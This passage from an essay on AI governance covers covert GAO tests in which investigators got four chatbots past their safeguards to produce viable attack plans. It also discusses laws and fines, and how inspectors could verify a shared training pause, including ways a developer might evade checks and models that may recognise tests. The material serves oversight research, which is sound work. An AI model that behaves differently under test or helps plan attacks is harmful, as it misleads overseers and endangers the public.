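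OpenAI risked embarrassment by giving the reviewers access, which is some evidence of good faith. But it had also just suffered a public disaster and needed to reassure people. A review that starts only after a disaster can't show how many smaller failures the company has kept private. A standing right for investigators to choose which incidents to examine would be better evidence.

### Tests the companies didn't know about

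In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking the companies for permission. Its investigators wanted to see whether the chatbots would help someone plan an attack. They wrote two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and one involving economic damage, and tried each on two of the chatbots.

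All four chatbots resisted somewhat, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans "largely viable", as MeriTalk reported when the findings became public on 18 November. GAO's Kevin Walsh concluded that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" operating them (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*).

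These tests avoided the weakness of Volkswagen's laboratory checks because the companies didn't know the tests were taking place. They also involved much longer exchanges than many standard tests. Anthropic itself warned in November that single questions and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves over a whole conversation, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

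The findings have important limits:

- GAO ran too few trials to estimate how often the safeguards fail or to compare the companies.
- Investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate these.
- GAO didn't test whether the chatbots were more helpful than an ordinary internet search, as Anthropic pointed out.
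- Some answers contained errors, and GAO didn't claim that a real attack would succeed.
- The companies have since released newer models and changed their safeguards.

OpenAI says that when it replayed the requests behind 325 responses, its newer Astra model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that nobody independently verified this. The public can't check GAO's work either, because GAO, for good reasons, kept its methods secret and didn't reveal which company produced which result. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

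None of the companies had promised that its safeguards were unbreakable, so the tests didn't prove that any had broken a promise. They did show that a safeguard can work some of the time and still fail to stop a persistent user. Covert tests of this kind also can't cover unreleased models.

### Which promises have legal force?

Voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer allows it. A law can make access compulsory or penalize a breach, though existing laws differ greatly in how far they do this.

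California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in Senate Bill 315.

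The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

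For a company earning $68 billion a year, which is four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the penalties compare as follows:

| Penalty | Amount | Time taken to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | About 8 minutes |
| New York's maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | About 23 minutes |
| The EU's maximum of 3 per cent | $2.04 billion | About 11 days |

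If the company doubled its revenue, it would earn enough to pay California's fine in half the time, but it would still need 11 days for the EU's. A percentage fine therefore reduces the part of the power shift problem that comes from growing wealth, but a developer might still gain more from a breach than it would lose, or become too important for a government to punish.

A lawsuit can also hurt a company by forcing it to hand over documents and explain its conduct under oath. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has ruled on these allegations yet, but the case could bring out evidence that OpenAI would not have volunteered.

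The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, and President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The signatories pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for that pledge, so the Accord may already have had some effect. But a company could appoint a friendly auditor with very little access and claim to have kept its word, and nobody could fine it.

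### How rivals could check a shared pause

Anthropic's main reason for not promising to pause alone is that less careful rivals might continue. Much of this difficulty would disappear if every leading developer joined a pause and could verify that the others were complying. Such a pause would also test how sincere the reason was, because a developer that refused to stop on account of its rivals would have a poor excuse for rejecting an agreement that reliably stopped them too.

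The developers would first have to agree on what to stop. They might ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power but let everyone keep serving customers. Inspectors would then count each developer's specialised chips and confirm their locations. To find hidden data centres, they could compare chip sales with the numbers developers declared, look for unexplained electricity use and encourage employees to report violations.

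Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. One possible solution is for the developer to keep a secure record of everything its chips do. Inspectors could select short stretches of work at random and run them again to see whether the results matched the record. If forbidden work made up a fraction f of all the stretches, and the inspectors checked n of them,

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

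If 1 per cent of the work were forbidden, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. If only 0.1 per cent were forbidden, 300 checks would have a 26 per cent chance, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. These figures hold only if the record includes all the chips and inspectors can recognise forbidden work.

Inspectors need to catch a serious violation before the violator gains a lead that other developers can't make up, but they don't have to catch every violation. If a secret training run would take four months to produce a much better model, an inspection system that usually detected it within one month might be good enough, because the other developers could resume their own work in time. If AI systems sped up research so much that the run took only two weeks, the same inspection system would be too slow.

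An agreement to pause AI development would still face several unsolved problems. Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary customer use, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the agreement allowed. Inspectors would have to examine a company's records without leaking its secrets, and would struggle to find chips that a government wanted to hide. Rival companies might break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products, unless a government approved the plan. They would also need to agree on what evidence would end the pause.

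Embedded evaluators could help verify a small, voluntary pause. METR has people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it might eventually be able to tell each company whether the other had paused. At OpenAI, though, it is assessing only one training run, so it wouldn't know whether the company had started another. Verifying a pause between the United States and China would be much harder, because each government would have to let people it distrusts inspect some of its most valuable technology.

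### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it shows | How a developer could fake or weaken it | Does it survive a rise in the developer's power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise | What the developer wants people to expect | Word it vaguely or rewrite it later | Poorly, unless someone can punish a breach |
| Money spent on safeguards | Some ability to keep a promise | Pay for tests and ignore the results | The ability may last, but the will to use it may not |
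| A refusal that costs the developer business | Willingness to make that sacrifice for that promise | Choose a sacrifice that publicity will repay | Partly, because later temptations may be larger |
| Results of announced tests | How a model behaves when its developer knows about the test | Prepare the model for the test or publish only good results | Poorly, especially if stronger models recognise tests |
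| Unannounced tests by outsiders | How well safeguards work for the public | Identify the testers and treat them differently | Yes for public models, but not for those the developer keeps to itself |
| An outside review of an incident | What went wrong, and whether the developer's account is accurate | Restrict the reviewers' time, records or interviews | Only if the developer can't refuse the next review |
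| Embedded evaluators | Whether daily practice matches the promise, if their task includes checking this | Narrow their task, withhold evidence or choose friendly evaluators | Only if the developer can't remove them |
| Reports from employees | What managers may have hidden | Discourage or dismiss employees who speak | Less well if AI systems replace many of the staff |
| A fixed legal fine | That a breach would have a price | Hide the breach or promise less in documents the law covers | Poorly, because the fine shrinks relative to revenue |
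| A legal fine based on revenue | That a breach would have a price even for a rich developer | Hide the breach or dispute what the law requires | Better, as long as a government can enforce it |
| A verified pause shared by rivals | Whether known chips are following the agreed limits | Use hidden chips or disguise training as ordinary use | Probably, if it starts before one developer is far ahead |
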